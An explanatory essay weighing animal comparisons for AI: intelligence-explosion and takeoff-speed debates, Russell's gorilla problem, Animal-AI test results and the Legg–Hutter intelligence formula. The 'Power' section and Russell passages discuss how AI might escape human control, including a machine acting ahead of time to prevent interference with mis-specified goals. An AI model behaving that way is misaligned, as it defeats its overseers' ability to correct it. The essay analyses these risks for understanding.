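Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates the question with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split further atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor the average was only 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. Self-improvement in an AI might likewise accelerate or fade, depending on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

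Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence about whether intelligence becomes much harder to increase at each step. If it does, evolution should have slowed down. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is a great simplification.

Yudkowsky's second piece of evidence is that the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking brought little benefit, mutations that let a smaller brain do the same work would have led brains to shrink, saving energy. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that better designs made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

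He thinks most of the gap must come from how the brain works rather than its size. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because the size of an organ can change fast. Evolution improved how the brain works through random mutations and without foresight, so an AI that understood its own design should find further improvements much faster.

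The energy argument shows that larger brains helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but not that they made our ancestors much more intelligent. If people competed mainly with each other, someone only slightly cleverer could still have had more children. Yudkowsky makes this distinction himself, and says we can learn little from the fossil record about how much intelligence a given increase in brain size provides.

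### Russell's gorilla problem

In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a similar comparison, which he calls the "gorilla problem," to make an argument about power. According to a summary by Shortform, future humans might be to superintelligent machines what gorillas are to us now. A Cato Institute review describes the book as largely about keeping control over such machines.

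Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes the argument without the gorilla comparison. He argues that our intelligence gives us power over other species and that we are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, so we will have to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than ourselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

The problem of controlling AI would arise however fast or slowly AI developed, even if it took a century to surpass us. Gorillas would likewise be no better off if humans had taken ten times as long to evolve.

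Russell's argument doesn't depend on the 2008 diagram either, which places a chimpanzee slightly to the left of the village idiot. He thinks a single scale of intelligence has some relevance for humans but is "completely inapplicable" to AI, because its abilities are too uneven. His argument only requires that machines become better than humans at achieving their objectives when machine and human objectives conflict.

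### Culture and the lone human

The main reply to the chimpanzee argument is that much of the human advantage comes from accumulated culture and not from the individual brain. No one has built a Moon rocket alone, and the teams that built them relied on mathematics, metallurgy and thousands of other skills that earlier generations had worked out and passed on. A person who grew up alone in a forest would have a human brain but none of these skills, and might not live much better than a chimpanzee.

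Other animals also learn during their lives, but most of what they learn disappears when they die. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that only genes carry information from one generation of animals to the next. That is slightly too strong, since some apes pass on habits, but none has built up a body of knowledge comparable to ours.

Slightly more accurate copying can greatly increase how much a species retains. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, cites experiments on this in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes on average at the tenth copy. At 95 per cent it comes at the twentieth, and at 99 per cent at the hundredth. A species that became only slightly better at imitation and teaching could therefore start to accumulate knowledge rather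 suddenly.

If that is what happened, the jump may have been a one-time gain, a possibility Yudkowsky considers at length. Humans are more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, and these advantages may explain part of the gap that would otherwise be attributed to better brains. But he thinks these advantages and better brains work together. He expects that chimpanzees would not understand linear algebra in a million years even if engineers could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another.

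### One set of tests for apes and children

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the cultural explanation by giving the same 16 tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. They should have led by about the same margin on every kind of task if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on social tasks if humans are specialised for learning from others.

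The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, and using a stick to pull in something out of reach. The social tasks included copying a solution someone had just demonstrated, following another person's gaze, and working out what someone had tried and failed to do.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
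| Age in years | 2.5 | 3 to 21 | 3 to 10 |
| Physical tasks, correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, correct | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children and chimpanzees scored about the same on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly support the cultural explanation and give no support to a general difference in intelligence.

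The children and chimpanzees had equal averages on the physical tasks but differed greatly on individual ones. The chimpanzees did better at using the stick, adding up quantities and following rewards that changed places. The children did better at three tasks that required judging causes, such as working out from a noise where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. Neither group dominated the other, in the sense used for the chess program and the mouse.

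Much of the children's lead on the social tasks comes from imitation. The overall social score averages three scales, and without the one for copying a demonstrated solution, the lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Guessing also makes differences on the physical tasks look smaller, because subjects could score by chance on 90 per cent of those tasks but only a third of the social ones. For example, on a task with two options, a subject who knows the answer in 36 per cent of trials and guesses in the rest will be right 68 per cent of the time.

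A common objection to such studies is that humans both design and administer the tests. Only the apes had to deal with a member of another species, often through a mesh panel. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no evidence that this mattered. The apes had also grown up in close contact with people. They approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did, and boldness did not predict their social scores.

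But even a bold ape may understand a human's gestures less well than another ape's. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and dogs have lived with people for thousands of years. Some of the social tasks may therefore measure both how well an animal understands others and how well it is adapted to humans.

The study also compares toddlers with apes that were mostly much older. It shows that humans have no general advantage at two and a half, but children's brains keep maturing after that age, so a general advantage could appear later without much help from culture.

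For the argument about AI, the results suggest that culture and brains can both be part of the explanation. The chimpanzees saw a human demonstrate the solution but rarely used it, so access to human knowledge was not enough. Humans needed a change in the brain to use culture, even if that change was quite specific.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on culture

In a conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Ngo said he had once found the chimpanzee argument fairly compelling but changed his mind when he looked at the details. He thought a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the jump from chimpanzees to humans, and that no such shift would occur when developers trained an AI.

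Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages that humans lacked. Nobody can enlarge a living brain or join two brains together, but a developer can run more and more of an AI. He compared the effect to human communication "squared". Ngo objected that in 2021 it was hard to improve a finished neural network by giving it more computing power. That objection has since weakened. For instance, OpenAI's model for the 2025 mathematics olympiad explored many lines of reasoning at once.

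Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that culture was a unique event. He expects the history of AI to contain thresholds of its own, which we can't name in advance because we don't yet know that history. This is a reasonable warning against assuming smooth progress, but it no longer relies much on the comparison with chimpanzees. That comparison provides one example of a threshold, and we can't infer from it where the next one is or how large it will be.

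Ngo answered that people will fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. An AI that can do nine tenths of a job is already useful if a person does the rest, so its influence should grow gradually as the gaps close. Early humans had no such help, and Ngo thinks they would have developed more gradually if there had been another intelligent species to learn culture from.

The two also disagreed about the order in which AI would gain abilities. Ngo expected AI to be better at scientific research than the least able people before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky doubted this because he thought real science required a deeper kind of thought than GPT-3 had. Ngo suggested that mathematics, like Go, might not need such depth. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science but pointed out that computers had mastered Go and not mathematics.

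AI systems have since settled open mathematical questions, while robots still struggle with housework. This is closer to Ngo's view that machines will gain some abilities long before others and people will supply the missing ones. It doesn't rule out a later threshold of the kind Yudkowsky expects.

### Christiano on what evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains the human jump differently. Evolution favours traits that help an individual reproduce, and making technology or passing on knowledge does little to help a chimpanzee do that. Quite simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both, but evolution did not select for them. An individual who teaches others may gain little, even if the group gains a great deal. When circumstances changed and these skills began to help individuals reproduce, the skills improved rapidly.

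AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a simple change makes an AI much more useful, they will probably adopt it early, while the system is still weak. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, therefore expects that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms the world almost as much. He forecasts that world output will double over four years before it doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even this "slow" path is extremely fast by ordinary standards.

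In his comments on the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. Evolution added a fairly small number of genes to an ape that was good at ape tasks, and the result could build nuclear plants. He concludes that designs that bring many abilities at once must exist, and that AI developers could come across one. He adds that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of our impact on the world.

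Yudkowsky's argument establishes that such designs are possible. Christiano can accept this, since he claims that developers will probably reach them through a series of useful intermediate systems. Evolution was not trying to produce useful intermediates, so the human case can't refute his claim, but it can't confirm it either. Yudkowsky complains that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default without describing the intermediate systems.

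In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo finds Christiano's argument plausible but far from convincing. He gives only a 30 per cent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book. Developers may also train systems on tasks that are easy to score and hope that other skills follow, as happened with GPT-3. Abilities that nobody selected for could then appear suddenly, much as they did in our ancestors.

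In the comments under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those closest to building a civilisation. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting another sudden jump, while a critic expects steady progress. The critic compares evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it fast. The sudden improvement doesn't mean that the student had learned badly before, only that algebra had not been the goal. Christiano himself is not certain, and still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

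### Speed

The chimpanzee comparison gives some reason to expect jumps in ability, but it can't show when they will happen. Using it as a forecast requires converting evolutionary time into engineering time. Yudkowsky calls the 10,000 years from early civilisation to the first AI systems an eyeblink for evolution, and equates them with about a month of AI development. A simple proportion gives a similar figure, since 10,000 years is a six-hundredth of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and a six-hundredth of AI's 75-year history is about six weeks.

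But those 10,000 years were about 400 human generations of farming, building and experimenting. If the time people need to make inventions is the better guide, the same history suggests a very slow process. The comparison doesn't establish which timescale is the better guide.

Culture weakens the case for a sudden jump in one respect, because AI systems start with it. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models already have much of what our ancestors took thousands of generations to accumulate, and they can't gain it again.

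AI systems could still share knowledge more completely than humans do. A surgeon needs years to teach another surgeon, but a developer can copy a trained system in minutes without losing anything it has learned. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold of sharing knowledge. He also gives the counterargument that the first 1 per cent may have brought most of the benefit. Humans with printed books already lose little of what they know, so perfect copying would help mainly by making training faster and cheaper. Copies that learned different things and then pooled them would gain more, if developers found a reliable way to do the pooling.

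The size of the gap between chimpanzees and humans also depends on the measure. This makes it unclear what it would mean for an AI to be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, as some people imagine. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains. When Herrmann and colleagues compared toddlers with chimpanzees, the gap was zero on physical tasks and 38 percentage points on social ones. For walking on the Moon, which twelve humans and no chimpanzees have done, no ratio can be calculated. Even the brain-size ratio would be hard to apply to a machine, because plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000.

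### Power

Most of these objections don't refute Russell's conclusion, because humans do have power over gorillas, whether it came from better brains, culture or both. But the cultural explanation changes what a dangerous AI would look like. An unarmed person alone with a gorilla has no power over it. Humans prevail through numbers, tools and organisation, so a single AI cleverer than any person might still be unable to control anything important.

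If human power comes from sharing knowledge and working together, AI systems might not have to be individually cleverer than people to outcompete human institutions. Millions of copies at roughly human level might do it by sharing knowledge and cooperating better than people do. The cultural reply therefore makes a rapid rise in individual intelligence less likely, but it leaves open another route to the same loss of control.

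Superior intelligence doesn't always bring complete power. People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats and still share most cities with them, because rats breed fast and need little. A superhuman AI might also lack complete power over people, because it might depend on them for electricity, chips and repairs for a long time.

The largest difference is that gorillas did not design humans, whereas developers choose what to train an AI system for, can test it before release and may be able to shut it down. Russell accepts that people will set the objectives, but he thinks they will almost certainly specify some of them wrongly, and that a sufficiently capable machine will pursue those anyway and act in advance to prevent interference. Whether he is right depends on how well developers can specify, test and correct a system's goals. The fate of gorillas is not evidence about that, because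 gorillas had no chance to shape human goals.

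## Giving AI systems the tests used on animals and children

People who rank AI above or below some animal rarely have results from a test that both have taken. For more than a century, psychologists have tested animals by hiding food and watching whether they find it, and a computer can simulate most of the equipment. In 2019, researchers in Britain and Spain released Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory where AI systems take such tests.

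### The Animal-AI arena

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes a small walled arena and an agent that sees it from ground level. The agent can only turn and move forwards or backwards. Green and yellow balls are food, but the test ends when the agent gets a green one. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor also ends the test, with a penalty. Testers build the apparatus from walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable blocks. There are 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions.

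The Animal-AI Olympics website lists animal experiments behind many of the competition's tasks. In similar tests, dairy cattle have chosen between the branches of a Y-shaped maze, dingoes have walked round a barrier and chicks have looked for an object that had moved out of sight. In the hardest tasks, the agent has to use a block as a tool, for example to pull food out of a red zone.

### Food behind a transparent wall

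In one kind of detour task, the food lies straight ahead behind a transparent wall. An agent that heads straight for the food runs into the wall. To reach the food, the agent has to go round the end of the wall, even though this first takes it further away.

The score starts at zero and falls by one point over the full time limit. If the food is worth 2 points and the limit is 500 steps, an agent that reaches the food in 200 steps scores 2 − 200/500 = 1.6, while one that hasn't reached it when time runs out scores −1. Testers usually set the pass mark so that an agent has to collect all the available food to pass.

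Crosby and colleagues checked what the tasks require by writing a simple program that steers towards food-coloured pixels and away from red ones. It passed 73 per cent of the Y-mazes but none of the detours, so heading for visible food is not enough to pass a detour. An agent could get round a particular wall by luck or habit, so the testers used walls of several shapes and kept the tasks secret until after the competition.

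### The 2019 competition

Sixty teams had four months to train an agent. They could practise with every object in the arena but didn't know how the tests would combine them. Most used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

| Type of task | Simple program | Best entrant | Average entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-mazes | 73% | 88% | 76% |
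| Mazes with several arms | 7% | 52% | 31% |
| Detours | 0% | 31% | 18% |
| Food that moves out of sight | 0% | 26% | 8% |
| Choosing the larger number of items | 41% | 50% | 41% |
| Food that falls or rests on objects | 41% | 44% | 31% |
| Tool use | 1% | 10% | 3% |

The averages include only entrants that beat the simple program overall. Even these entrants were no better than the program at choosing the larger number of items, although the program cannot count.

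### Children aged six to ten

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks into an online game and compared 52 children with 30 of the competition's AI agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged 0.61 and the agents 0.34. The two groups did about equally well at fetching food in an open arena and at choosing between foods they could see. The children did better at everything else, although both groups did badly at tool use.

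The researchers excluded children and agents that did too badly on the four easiest tasks. This rule removed 7 of 59 children but 24 of 54 agents, so the gap between the two groups would probably have been wider without it. The children also had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, and could learn during the test. They played at home, where a parent may have helped. Older children did not clearly do better than younger ones, and experience with video games seemed to matter more than age.

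The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, both averaged 0.49, which put them at the 22nd percentile of the children. Their percentiles varied widely from one group of tasks to another.

| Type of task | ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching food in the open | 97 | 46 |
| Choosing between visible foods | 38 | 72 |
| Getting round obstacles | 12 | 4 |
| Avoiding dangerous areas | 79 | 75 |
| Familiar tasks with new colours or shapes | 1 | 18 |
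| Moving while the lights go out | 62 | 74 |
| Food that moves out of sight | 25 | 0 |
| Tool use | 32 | 21 |

The two agents had equal average scores, but each did better than the other on some tasks. Ironbar fetched food better than nearly all the children but did worse than nearly all of them when the colours or shapes changed. Both agents ran into the transparent wall and kept pushing, while most children did considerably better.

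### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model tried every task three times. It received a picture of the arena and wrote commands for an agent, such as to turn 90 degrees to the left. After the agent carried them out, the model received another picture.

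The models passed some tasks on the two easiest levels and a few on three others, but almost none of the rest. They never did better than the ten best competition agents as a group, and the children outperformed them on every level. Because the children had watched a two-minute introduction, the researchers also gave the models a worked example with pictures and retested them on the three easiest levels. The example made little difference overall, though GPT-4o's score on obstacles rose to the lower end of the children's range.

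The controls probably account for part of the gap. A model that turned 180 degrees in one command never saw food 90 degrees to its side. Models often aimed slightly off and missed the food. They also had at most 30 turns to write commands in each task, while the children could correct their course continuously. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that steering may sometimes have been harder than the intended problem.

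There are few later results from the arena. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, tested Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning program that had done well in the video game *Minecraft*. They trained it on the actual test tasks, an advantage the 2019 entrants didn't have. It would still have come only 25th out of 64 in the competition, though the researchers think more training would have helped.

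*PhysicsMind* (2026) tested newer language models with questions about pictures, on which guessing gives about 25 per cent. GPT-5 did best on levers and centres of mass, with 70 per cent on each, and a smaller OpenAI model did best on Newton's first law, with 85 per cent. These scores show some knowledge of physics, but a model that can explain why a transparent wall blocks the way might still steer into it. The 2024 arena scores are also a poor guide to how the models of 2026 would do in the arena.

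### The scale of nature

If an AI passed every test that mice pass but failed those that only monkeys pass, placing it at a level between mouse and monkey would assume that animals form a series. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell disputed this assumption in *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology* (1969).

Hodos and Campbell complained that psychologists compared fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if they were successive stages on the way to humans. The idea goes back to the ancient "scale of nature", which ranked living things from lowest to highest. Evolution instead produced a branching tree. Today's fish are our distant cousins, not our ancestors, and their lineage has been evolving for as long as ours. The usual order also doesn't follow how closely animals are related to us, since mice are more closely related to humans than cats are.

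Different animal lineages have evolved different skills. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, mention pigeons that find their way home from over 100 kilometres away, dogs that understand human gestures and New Caledonian crows that make hooked tools. One could still defend a single scale from animals to humans by arguing that some of these skills aren't intelligence. Pothos and Widdows wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for flying home, just as they wouldn't call a person intelligent for learning to walk, because nearly every member of the species can do it.

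But excluding skills that evolution gives to a whole species would also change the comparison with AI, because it would rule out much of what a cat does better than a language model, such as landing on a narrow shelf.

### Why an animal may fail a test

Researchers can still compare species on a single task, but a failure is hard to interpret. Elephants, for example, seemed unable to use sticks to reach food. An elephant holds a stick with its trunk, which it also needs to smell and feel the food. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder and colleagues gave a young elephant called Kandula a large plastic cube. He rolled the cube under some fruit that was out of reach and stood on it to get the food.

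In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed experiments on animals from fish to apes and argued that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. When one species failed a task that another passed, the reason might be poor eyesight, little interest in the reward or a body unsuited to the task. He made an exception for humans because they have language.

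Macphail's critics replied that his claim was almost impossible to refute, since one can always suggest another reason for an animal's failure. His argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who ranks a chimpanzee above a goldfish in intelligence, but it does not establish that the two are equal.

Later studies compared many species on one task. In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues tested animals of 36 species. One test put food inside a transparent cylinder open at the ends. Species differed greatly in how often they went to an open end instead of reaching straight for the food, and great apes did very well. This looks like evidence against Macphail, though some of the animals may have had more experience with transparent objects. Ravens later did as well as great apes on the same task, with far smaller brains, so the results don't support the ladder either.

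Psychologists can change the conditions of a test to find out why an animal fails it. If a fish fails both when slightly hungry and when very hungry, its appetite is probably not the reason. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) points out that psychologists also adapt the task to the species.

Some failures in the arena have been similarly misleading. On tasks with falling or supported food, the average entrant did worse than the simple program. Crosby and colleagues found that many agents ignored food in the upper half of their view, presumably because they had trained mostly with food on the floor. These agents' low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether they understood gravity.

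For a similar reason, the children did badly on average at two tasks that involved pulling food within reach with a hook, although human babies can solve a physical version at about 42 weeks. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the hook in the game was too large to see all at once. The game also had no command for pulling, so players had to push the hook from the other side or reverse into it. The low scores are therefore not good evidence that a ten-year-old understands hooks less well than a baby.

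Explanations for a failed test are easier to check for AI systems than for animals, because a developer can reset a system and run it again with finer controls or more pictures. If the system still fails under many different conditions, it is more likely to lack the ability being tested.

### Ayumu's memory for numerals

A failure can also reflect a lack of practice. In *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested a young chimpanzee named Ayumu, who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared scattered across a touchscreen, and white squares then covered them. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals.

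When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, Ayumu was right about 80 per cent of the time, while university students managed about 40 per cent. Even in 2007, the result applied to only one young chimpanzee, because Ayumu's mother, Ai, got worse as the display time became shorter, as the students did. Many people still took it to mean that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than humans.

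Ayumu had also practised far more than the students. In a 2009 study, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns let people practise the same task, and the participants' accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. So the original result is not good evidence that humans are naturally worse at the task.

The same problem affects comparisons with AI, since it isn't obvious how much practice each side should get. A language model may have read thousands of descriptions of a task but never performed it, while a competition agent may have spent millions of steps in the arena. On Ayumu's task, an ordinary program that stores the position of each numeral would make no mistakes but would have none of Ayumu's other abilities.

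### Is AI less intelligent than a cat?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known comparisons between AI and pets. In June 2023 he said that AI was not yet as intelligent as a dog. In May 2024 a researcher who had just left OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that developers first needed a hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat".

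LeCun mainly means understanding the physical world, remembering, reasoning and planning. For example, a cat can judge whether a shelf will hold it and plan a jump. He also says that animals and people learn new skills from much less experience than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while developers have trained self-driving cars on far more.

Whether living things learn from little experience depends on how one measures experience. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. That makes roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, though the child has heard far fewer words than that text contains. LeCun uses this calculation to argue that text alone can't teach a system enough about the world.

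Nobody seems to have given cats and language models the same set of tests. The arena includes simulated versions of the boxes that cats had to escape from in the psychologist Edward Thorndike's experiments in the 1890s, and the best competition agents passed 9 of these 18 tests. But Thorndike's cats usually needed many attempts to learn to escape, while the agents had not seen the tests before.

Cats fail some tests of physical understanding. In *Domestic Cats Do Not Show Causal Understanding in a String-Pulling Task* (2009), Whitt and colleagues offered 15 cats food on the end of a string. All learned to pull a single string, but when there were two parallel strings and only one had food attached, no cat consistently chose the right one. A language model can easily say which string to pull, though it may be unable to perform the action.

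LeCun's comparison of cats with language models is plausible for moving through an unfamiliar house, where a cat copes with furniture, stairs and other animals. It is false for mathematics, translation and programming, so neither is better at everything. Both can do some planning, such as a jump for a cat or a computer program for a language model.

LeCun still doesn't expect language models to reach human-level intelligence. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to develop world models, systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. But his 2026 paper with Goldfeder and colleagues argues that even human intelligence isn't general. That view fits better with the claim that cats have particular abilities AI lacks than with an overall ranking of the two.

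LeCun also used the cat to suggest that worries about controlling very capable AI were premature. The comparison only weakly supports this, because the abilities that would make an AI dangerous may not be the ones cats have. For example, breaking into a computer network doesn't require the ability to jump or hunt.

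## One formula for the intelligence of any agent

Ranking a cat against a language model requires deciding how much each task counts. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a formula that gives a weight to every task a computer could simulate. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent can be a program, an animal or a person.

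### How the formula works

Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. With biased coins, another guess may earn more reward, and an intelligent agent would notice this after some rounds.

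The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by what it would do after any sequence of events |
| μ | An environment |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment |
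| Σ | The sum over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000, and one with a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000.

The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people answer 10 when asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next one. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so Legg and Hutter consider a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence.

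*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The number series shows that testers reward simple answers, but that doesn't mean the world an agent has to deal with is simple.

The formula also has to compare quick learners with slow ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 at each, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the slow one leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by capping the total reward at 1. Each environment's schedule of rewards then determines how much an agent gains by accepting lower rewards early for higher rewards later.

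### Which agents score highest

Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter place it below a simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. The simple program can exploit easy patterns in almost any environment. By the same reasoning, a mouse can learn from rewards in many settings, so it would probably outrank a chess program.

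Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, so a person who received only symbols and rewards might do little better than some learning programs.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, achieves the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and assigning higher probabilities to simpler ones. It updates these probabilities after each observation and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI scores highest because it maximises the same weighted average that the formula calculates.

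However, AIXI is not the best agent in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by such an agent, which starts with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving software would drive better, though it would do worse at almost everything else.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

Finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out every shorter one. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. A researcher may find a short program but usually can't prove it is the shortest, so neither K nor AIXI's choices can be computed in general.

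Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing agents in a large random sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-Test, which asks people to complete series of letters. For example, a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. People's results looked reasonable, but Legg and Hutter object that the test covers only prediction, while success in the world also requires action.

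### The theoretical end of a continuum

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, uses the score to describe a continuum. It runs from human-level AGI to ASI, which outperforms large groups of experts, and then to AIXI at the theoretical end. This lets them discuss progress beyond AGI without fixing an exact threshold for AGI or ASI.

They call this use of the score "not literal", and they give no score for any real system. They also accept that a system's abilities may be very uneven compared with a person's, which a single score would hide. Their comparison with AIXI applies to a method of training rather than a finished model, because AIXI begins without experience and a finished language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text.

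Genewein and colleagues consider the objection that most computable tasks interest no one. One could restrict the measure to tasks that interest people now or will in the future, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. It would also require someone to decide what will interest people.

Even a known score would not support claims that one mind is thousands of times more intelligent than another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that no agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give every agent full reward and others give none. They consider it natural to choose weights that give a random agent a score of 1/2. With those weights, no agent could score twice as much as a random one.

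### How the weights decide the order

Suppose two agents face only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent B earns 0.4 and 0.6. If the maze has a one-bit program and the card game a two-bit program, the maze has a weight of 1/2 and the card game 1/4. Real environments would need much longer programs, but the arithmetic would be the same.

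| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the maze | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Reward in the card game | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Score if the maze counts 1/2 and the card game 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Score if the maze counts 1/4 and the card game 1/2 | 0.325 | 0.40 |

With the same two agents, A leads if the maze is the simpler environment, and B leads if the card game is. B overtakes A once the card game counts more than 1.25 times as much as the maze, and it counts twice as much if it is simpler by just one bit.

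The number of bits, K, depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. If a machine has a built-in command for chess, chess becomes a very simple environment. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long file, but K is an exponent in the formula, so ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

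Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that using a different reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Genewein and colleagues write that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant, but that it may matter in practice.

Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. They take any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that behaves normally until the agent breaks the rule and gives no reward after that. A suitably chosen reference machine gives this environment most of the weight, so an agent that follows the rule, even by doing nothing, scores almost as high as any agent can.

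AIXI can also score close to the minimum, as measured with an ordinary reference machine, if its own reference machine leads it to expect punishment for breaking a bad enough rule. It never breaks the rule, so it never finds out that the punishment isn't real. Prediction is less vulnerable to the choice of machine, because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors when the task is to predict a computable sequence.

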